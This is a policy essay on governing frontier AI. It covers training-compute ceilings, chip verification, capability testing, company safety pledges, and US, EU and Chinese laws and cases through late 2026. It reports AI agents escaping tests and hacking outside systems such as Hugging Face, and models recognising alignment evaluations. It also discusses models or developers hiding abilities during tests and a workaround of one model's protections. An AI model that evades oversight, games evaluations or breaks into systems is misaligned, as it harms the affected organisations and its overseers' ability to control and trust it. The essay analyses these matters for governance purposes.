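A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text. To make each prediction, the computer uses every weight, also called a parameter, in about one multiplication and one addition. It then needs roughly four more operations per weight to work out how to change the weights so that the model predicts better. That gives a simple estimate:

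training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or 10^24, floating-point operations (FLOP). Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards the estimate. Inspectors can check the estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. If a company declares a small model but its chips ran at full speed for three months, the two figures will not match.

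Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for training new models, with monitoring starting at 10^22. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^25, and crossing it has milder consequences. The act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 24 trillion training tokens to reach it. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

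The draft treaty's technical body could authorize exceptions for activities such as medical technology, even above the ceiling. The legality of a very large training run would then depend partly on its purpose, although the rule otherwise applies regardless of purpose.

The main advantage of counting operations is that regulators can do it before training, when there is no model to test. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also favour training compute as the trigger for a pause, although they call it an indirect proxy for risk.

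### Sixteen chips

A ceiling on operations works only if unmonitored chips are too slow to reach it. The draft treaty lets people keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip designed by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. In training, one H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen therefore perform 6.4 × 10^15 per second:

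- To reach 10^22 FLOP, they need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.
- To reach 10^24 FLOP, they need a hundred times as long, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume that the owner uses 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast, and keeps the chips busier. Under either set of assumptions, someone with two servers could secretly train a small model but would need years to train a prohibited one.

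The margin is much smaller for existing models. Developers have already published many models above 10^24 FLOP, so the draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored chips could pass that limit in six months on the slower assumption, or in about ten weeks on the faster one.

### Better algorithms

As algorithms improve, any fixed computation threshold gradually allows more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Over two years, that compounds to a factor of 4 to 36.

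If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, it will be nine times as efficient in two years. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model about as good as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is close to the EU's threshold. To keep the best legal model from becoming more capable, negotiators would have to cut the ceiling to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored chips could reach that in under seven months, compared with five years for the current ceiling.

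The computation needed for a given level of AI performance is falling, but the rate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about sevenfold in two years. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a fall of about 40-fold to threefold over two years. A newer estimate found that the price of running open-weight models that do equally well on a hard science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This estimate covers the cost of using a model, not of training it.

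*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computation. In the few cases it found, the required computation fell by a median of about tenfold a year, though the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. If this estimate were right, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in two years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in 18 days.

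A treaty ceiling that fell automatically by the same average percentage each year would be needlessly strict in quiet years and far too loose after a breakthrough, because algorithmic progress is uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains at the scale of 2023 models (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older design to the transformer. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training text.

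The same paper found that gains were much smaller in small training runs. An earlier estimate put a decade's progress at a factor of 22,000, but at 10^16 FLOP it may have been only a factor of about 20, less than the improvement in hardware. This is mildly reassuring, because secret projects would probably be small. But 10^22 FLOP is a million times more than 10^16, so the finding may not apply to the runs that matter here.

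### Computation after training, and distillation

Training compute also leaves out what happens after a model is trained. A reasoning model writes out many steps before it answers, and it usually does better when allowed to write more. An operator can also run many copies and keep the best answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in their Carnegie Endowment paper that a system's abilities increasingly come from this extra computation and from the software around the model.

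Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement now looks out of date. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to use international coordination to "pace" AI research done by AI systems. If today's models can find better training methods, a treaty has to control what chips run as well as what they train.

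In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model's training compute does not include the compute used to train the stronger model, so a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could acquire some of the capabilities of one trained with 10^26. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

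Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competitors. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If it was even one factor, a Chinese model's training compute understates the total compute used to develop its abilities.

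Under the draft treaty, a developer who wanted to train a model above 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors all the training data and code, so that the inspectors could look for another model's outputs. Inspectors would not check training runs below 10^22 FLOP.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel regularly revise the compute threshold, which it could lower whenever a model matched earlier leading models with less computation. Belfield describes a threshold of 10^26 that is meant to rise so that it covers only a few frontier models. They disagree about what makes a model dangerous. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the danger comes from being ahead of what society has learned to handle, but it should fall as algorithms improve if a certain level of ability is dangerous whenever somebody reaches it.

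### Testing for dangerous abilities

States could instead restrict any model with dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers or guiding a beginner through making a virus. This would cover a small model that gained its abilities through clever algorithms or distillation. But testing comes after training, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during such a test.

Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests as the main trigger because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. Testing also has practical limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and the cost of computation were putting pressure on testers while the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

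Models have also become better at recognizing tests. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In Anthropic's own audits, tools that read a model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a particular choice it made in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

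These figures come from tests of behavior rather than ability. In a test of ability, the worry is that a model will do badly on purpose. If it writes a working computer virus, it has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected it was being tested, unless it had seen the answer in training. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may not have tried. Results from ability tests could therefore justify restricting a model, but they are much weaker grounds for declaring one safe.

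Developers have a reason to want a low score, since a high one would bring restrictions. They could hide a model's abilities during testing, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Testers can make hiding harder by training a copy of the model on the task to bring out whatever ability it has, but that takes more time and computation, which Axios reports they already lack.

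A treaty could use both triggers and test only models above a compute threshold, as Scholefield and colleagues suggest. That would spare most developers, but the decision about the most powerful models would still depend on tests that those models are the most likely to recognize.

### Finding the chips

The *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, divides verification into three tasks: tracking chips, checking that the chips are not doing large-scale training, and certifying model tests. Inspectors would have to find fairly small groups of chips. The table uses the same speed per chip as before and assumes that large clusters lose no efficiency. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily authorities could find each cluster.

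| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 days | 9–10 months | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy, from its size and power use |

The cluster of 1,000 chips is the most troublesome. It would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which is little for a government, and it could train a prohibited model in a month. Scher and colleagues rely largely on domestic authorities to find clusters of this size. These authorities can require owners to report their chips, study sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. This should work against a private company, but domestic authorities will not report chips that their own government is hiding.

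New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips use. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring at the factory by allowing inspectors to watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years. China's emerging chip industry makes monitoring harder, because a government could build a separate supply chain out of inspectors' sight.

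### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still have to know what the chips are computing. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s says it uses them only to run a chatbot. Inspectors could check this in several ways:

1. They measure the site's power use, heat and network traffic, and compare them with what a chatbot should produce.
2. They require slow cables between the chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables let the company serve its customers but make large-scale training impractical.
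3. They choose entries at random from the company's log, run the same jobs again and see whether the results match.
4. They add up the declared jobs and ask whether these account for all the work the chips could have done.

The fourth check is much like nuclear material accounting and has the same weakness at large plants. A 1% error at this site would equal the work of 1,000 chips, enough to reach the ceiling in 29 days. Inspectors would need the other checks to show that nobody had used the missing 1% for a single training run.

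Cameras, seals, power meters and resident inspectors already exist. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Applying these tools to a data centre mostly requires money and consent. But Scher and colleagues say that research on AI verification is at an early stage, and that algorithms may change enough to make some checks obsolete, such as the one on cables.

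Most methods that would work remotely are still being researched. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to a random chip. A late answer may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. Other proposals would build into the chip a limit on operations, or a licence that the owner must renew to keep it running. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use.

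Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such features would take two to five years to develop if they had to resist a capable government that feared getting caught. Manufacturers would then need more time to build new chips or modify old ones. Until then, Scher and colleagues think inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were off.

Owners also have secrets to protect. The UN scientific advisers' brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets the goal of confirming facts about training, tests and use without exposing confidential information or weakening a system's security. The draft treaty would let sensitive sites, such as military data centres, replace some foreign visits with automated checks. That might make the treaty easier for armed forces to accept, but it would also give a cheating government an obvious place to hide a secret project.

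If a government never declares its chips, other states have to rely on spies, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers to find them. A secret AI project would need skilled people, any of whom might talk. But Western governments took 16 years to learn the full extent of the work at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, despite its huge staff. A similar delay would make whistleblowers useless against a cluster that could finish its work in a month.

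Law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That seems right for large declared data centres. An article in War on the Rocks calls monitoring training compute "moderately transparent", because data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could require owners to hand over logs.

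The same article draws a lesson from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year of suspicious underground tremors, and the Soviet Union offered three. Each government based its figure on how much doubt it would accept, not on seismology. They could not agree, so the treaty left out underground tests. AI negotiators would face a similar decision about clusters of around 1,000 chips. Leaving those out would be riskier than leaving out underground tests, because the clusters could train models the treaty prohibits.

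### Chips and fissile material

Advanced chips are most like nuclear material in their scarcity. Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, as are advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Stockpiled chips go out of date unless better algorithms make up for their age, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years.

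But physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb. Weapons designers have found ways to use less, but they cannot cut the amount by two-thirds every year, and a few kilograms will still be dangerous decades from now. Nothing comparable fixes the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, so AI inspectors might have to revise their thresholds every year, whereas IAEA inspectors have used the same significant quantities for decades.

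A large data centre can be much easier to detect than an enrichment plant, because it needs as much electricity as a town and satellites can see it. Its past activity is harder to check, because chips leave no trace of their work like the uranium particles that Afina and Lewis had in mind. If nobody was watching when the training took place, inspectors would depend on logs that the owner might have altered.

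The biggest difference between plutonium and an AI model is that the model can be copied. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. If someone steals enough plutonium for a bomb, the owner's accounts will eventually show the loss, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original untouched. Klyman and Piliero also point out that once a developer has published a model, users can cheaply remove its protections by training it a little further. Counting chips can therefore help stop someone from making a dangerous model, but it helps little once the model is in circulation.

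### Checking purpose instead

Inspectors would still have to do this work under a purpose test. Suppose a treaty allowed every model except those intended for attack. Inspectors could not tell from a model's weights what its developer wanted it for, so they would have to study training data, internal messages and users' requests. That is more intrusive than counting chips. A government with something to hide could also declare a commercial purpose, which almost any general-purpose model could plausibly serve.

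Checking how people use a model is also harder technically. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to tell whether chips are training a new model than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. AI companies already scan requests for signs of work on biological weapons, but it is unclear how much these scans miss. Foreign inspectors who repeated them would be reading millions of people's private conversations.

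Better algorithms do not make a purpose test obsolete, because designing a nerve agent for an attack is a crime whether it takes one chip or 100,000. But police usually establish purpose from messages, purchases and the attack itself. Governments that want assurance before anything has happened will rarely have such evidence about each other, so they can more easily check the number of chips in a building, even if their count is off by 1%.

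## How developers' promises and national laws have held up

A national regulator can demand a company's records and enter its buildings without asking a rival government, which makes its job easier than an international inspector's. People who would leave careful developers to their own commitments and national law rely on this advantage. Companies have made such commitments since 2023, and the first laws written for frontier models now apply, so both can be judged on their record.

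### Promises to stop

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

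That condition is hazard-based, but each company set its own thresholds, decided for itself whether a model had crossed them, and could rewrite the framework later. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and some signatories missed the deadline. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025.

Two leading developers have weakened their safety commitments. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* that, under the new version, the company would delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under those terms, a developer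 in second place would have no duty to delay, however dangerous its model. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more cautious than the competitor.

Both companies published their changes, but both made them because of competition. Anthropic explained that pausing unilaterally would not help if less careful companies carried on, which is premise 4 of the argument for a ban. Scher and colleagues conclude from this premise that states need a treaty, while Anthropic concluded that it should keep going. A stopping condition that a company will drop under competitive pressure is least likely to work when several companies are closely matched, as they are now.

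### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, meaning AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

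1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

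The Accord covers more than misuse. It applies to training as well as release, and even a company with excellent intentions would need all four layers. However, it has no penalty or enforcer, and unlike the Seoul commitments, it includes no point at which a company must stop. Trump called it morally binding. When asked why anyone should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, he answered "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

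The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely finished. The Accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

The third layer also needs auditors who know what to look for. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that proposals for audits and severe-risk evaluations relied on methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the firms being audited will help decide what counts as a good audit.

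### Bills in Congress

On the day of the Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He used unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a frontier model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Cruz told the Senate that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal answer to the growing number of state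 laws. He said he was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican majority leader and a Democratic senator.

One objection does not show that most senators opposed Warner's bill. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties had stalled by then, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

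The drafts in circulation were mostly hazard-based. An earlier bill, which the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published in July, would have covered any model that performed very well, or could be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It did not mention anyone's purpose. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the bill as requiring tests but not a licence, because the director of the National Security Agency could only share guidance with the developer afterwards. A draft from Senate negotiators went further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it combined a duty of care with a federal power to block models, and would have overridden state AI laws.

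Overriding state laws matters because the states have acted and Congress has not. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress replaced those laws with a weaker federal rule, the country would have less regulation.

### Laws now on the books

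| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
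| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same developers as in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
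| China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Control content; many services also need a security assessment and registration | Regulators can suspend the service | Set by other laws |

The EU's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order the provider to reduce a risk. A fine of 3% of turnover would hurt any developer, but California's maximum fine of $1 million is a tiny part of the cost of training one frontier model.

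California's law applies because of a hazard, but it mostly regulates whether developers are honest. A developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalize the developer for not following it. This makes a voluntary commitment enforceable, which is an improvement, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. In June 2025, the New York legislature passed a stricter bill that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated a version closer to California's.

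Whether a developer must report an incident depends on how the law defines one. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report on that ground. Another ground covers models that deceive their developer, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would do better. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, three of its four triggers for an incident report, including loss of control, require no harm.

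China has the most demanding check before release, but it mainly serves political control. Providers must keep their systems' output in line with "core socialist values". The 2023 measures do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. An official Chinese framework on AI safety discussed loss of control in 2025, but it is guidance, not law.

### The order against two Anthropic models

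On 12 June 2026 the US government took two models off the market using a power that Congress had not designed for AI. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

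The government did not publish the order, but reporters and lawyers soon described its contents. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days.

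The order was partly hazard-based and partly intent-based. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. The first, a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, is hazard-based because it concerns the technology. The second, the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, is intent-based because it concerns the user. But the licence requirement applied to every foreigner regardless of country or purpose, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. Americans were exempt, even those with criminal intent.

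Anthropic thought that the government was reacting to a reported way around Fable 5's protections. It said the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any workaround. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but outsiders could not check its claims because the government had not published its evidence. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the Office of Representative Liccardo asked what principled distinction separated these models from others. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none were required to.

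Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation with AI companies, which stated that it did not authorize compulsory licensing. The signed version cut the requested period of government access to new models from 90 days in a draft to 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In August the administration agreed on a detailed voluntary framework with the companies but kept the text private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

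The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the result is voluntary in name only. Its best evidence is that two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The Center, which is close to the Democratic Party, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to the lack of public criteria and court review, which would let a president favour one company over another.

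The episode shows that a national government can stop the use of a model within hours, far faster than any treaty body could. It is weaker evidence that such powers protect against loss of control. The order restricted who could use the models, so American staff could legally have kept running both inside the company. That summer's break-ins came from this kind of internal work. Amodei's company asked for a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

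### What companies have disclosed and held back

Companies have done several things that no law required. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the intrusion at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had noticed it. But Anthropic found its own cases by searching its records, and in September it published a harsher judgment of its models than it had given in July. A company that cared only about its reputation would probably not have revised its July judgment.

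Anthropic and OpenAI have also let in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

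These arrangements go well beyond the six days that METR's investigators spent at OpenAI in the summer. They put something close to the Accord's third layer into practice within two months. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority. An examiner works for a regulator that can fine or close the bank, and the bank cannot refuse the visit. METR can publish what it finds, but it cannot order Anthropic to stop anything.

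Developers have withheld models too, including the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Basu reports that Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". In November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

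Withholding a model from release protects the public from its misuse but does less to prevent loss of control, because the company's own staff and agents still use the model, perhaps with fewer protections than customers would have. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Warnings and dismissals

Most of the evidence against relying on developers' good faith comes from inside the companies. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI had the knowledge that supporters of self-regulation expect developers to have, but did not act on it.

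Ten days later OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

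Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the dismissals were justified. The three dismissed employees may have disclosed something they should not have. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees, and the three wrote that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An embedded assessor depends on staff who will speak frankly, so such reluctance could reduce the value of the agreements OpenAI signed the following month.

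The November Axios report is more worrying, though vaguer. It said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report relies on anonymous doubts rather than measurements, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to journalists. Still, it suggests that the companies' frameworks have not persuaded many of the people who know them best. With a firm stopping condition in place, the dispute would at least have been about whether a model had crossed a stated line.

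### Lawsuits and investigations

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The case therefore depends on whether OpenAI took enough care, not on whether it intended harm. It could establish what precautions a reasonable developer takes during tests, but the state filed it four months after the attack, and a judgment may take years.

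Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the plaintiffs want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. Basu notes that Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus, while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

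The nonprofits are using one state's consumer law to seek something close to the hazard-based halt in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A judge may well think that a legislature should make such a decision. If the nonprofits won, the order would bind only five American defendants.

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

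The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that escapes by accident and breaks into a real company fits this definition poorly, even though it is acting outside the laboratory. The Commission has a better argument for models already on the market, because the act requires their providers to deal with systemic risks that arise from development as well as from use. This requirement might cover the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the unreleased research model.

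### Gaps that better national law could close

Most of these rules begin to apply when a company offers a model to the public. Warner's bill would have measured its 45-day period back from the release date, the EU act applies to models placed on the market, and China's measures cover services offered to the public. A company can meanwhile run a more capable model internally for months. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not let the state act on them.

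A legislature could close this gap on its own by attaching duties to the start of a large training run or to the first internal use. The text of *The FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Representative Trahan moves toward this approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and licensed outside organizations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced such risks enough. The EU could also narrow its research exemption, for example by excluding any test in which an agent might reach the internet. If the change applied only above a compute threshold, it would barely affect universities working with small models.

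National law could also fix the weaknesses of the voluntary arrangements without a treaty. It could give embedded assessors a right of entry, protect employees who speak to them, require the criteria for blocking a model to be published, and let a court review the decision. It could cover testers such as AISI as well as developers.

National law is well suited to solving the problem of competition between companies in one country. If every American developer has to pass the same test, a careful company does not lose its place to a careless competitor. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching the largest stock-market listings in history would regulate themselves rather than maximize their value. A mandatory standard would remove that choice, which may be why some executives have asked for one.

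### Gaps that need other states

A national standard does not bind foreign competitors, and governments, like companies, weaken their own rules to avoid falling behind. Cruz described AI development as a race with China when he objected to Warner's bill. A government could still impose modest duties, such as monitoring agents during tests, without losing much ground. But a long halt would give up the American lead, so Congress would be unlikely to order one unless China stopped too.

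Governments also exempt themselves from AI laws. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and no regulator can demand access to another country's military models. If armies and intelligence agencies end up with the most capable systems, only an agreement between states could regulate those systems.

National law can address some of the harm that AI causes abroad. A country can require its developers to compensate foreign victims and to warn other governments when an agent escapes. But it cannot make other countries do the same, and AI has no equivalent of the convention on notifying other states of reactor accidents.

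The EU can influence developers elsewhere because they want to sell to its 450 million people. Smaller countries have less to bargain with, and even the EU has little power over a company that trains a model abroad and never offers it in Europe. Foreign governments had equally little influence over the June order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the two models had weakened the cyber defences of American allies, who had no vote on the decision to withdraw them.

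## Would rival states accept and keep an agreement?

Only an agreement between states could close the gaps that national laws leave, and it would need both the United States and China. Their leaders discussed AI at summits in September and November 2026 but have agreed on very few limits on it.

### Where diplomacy stands

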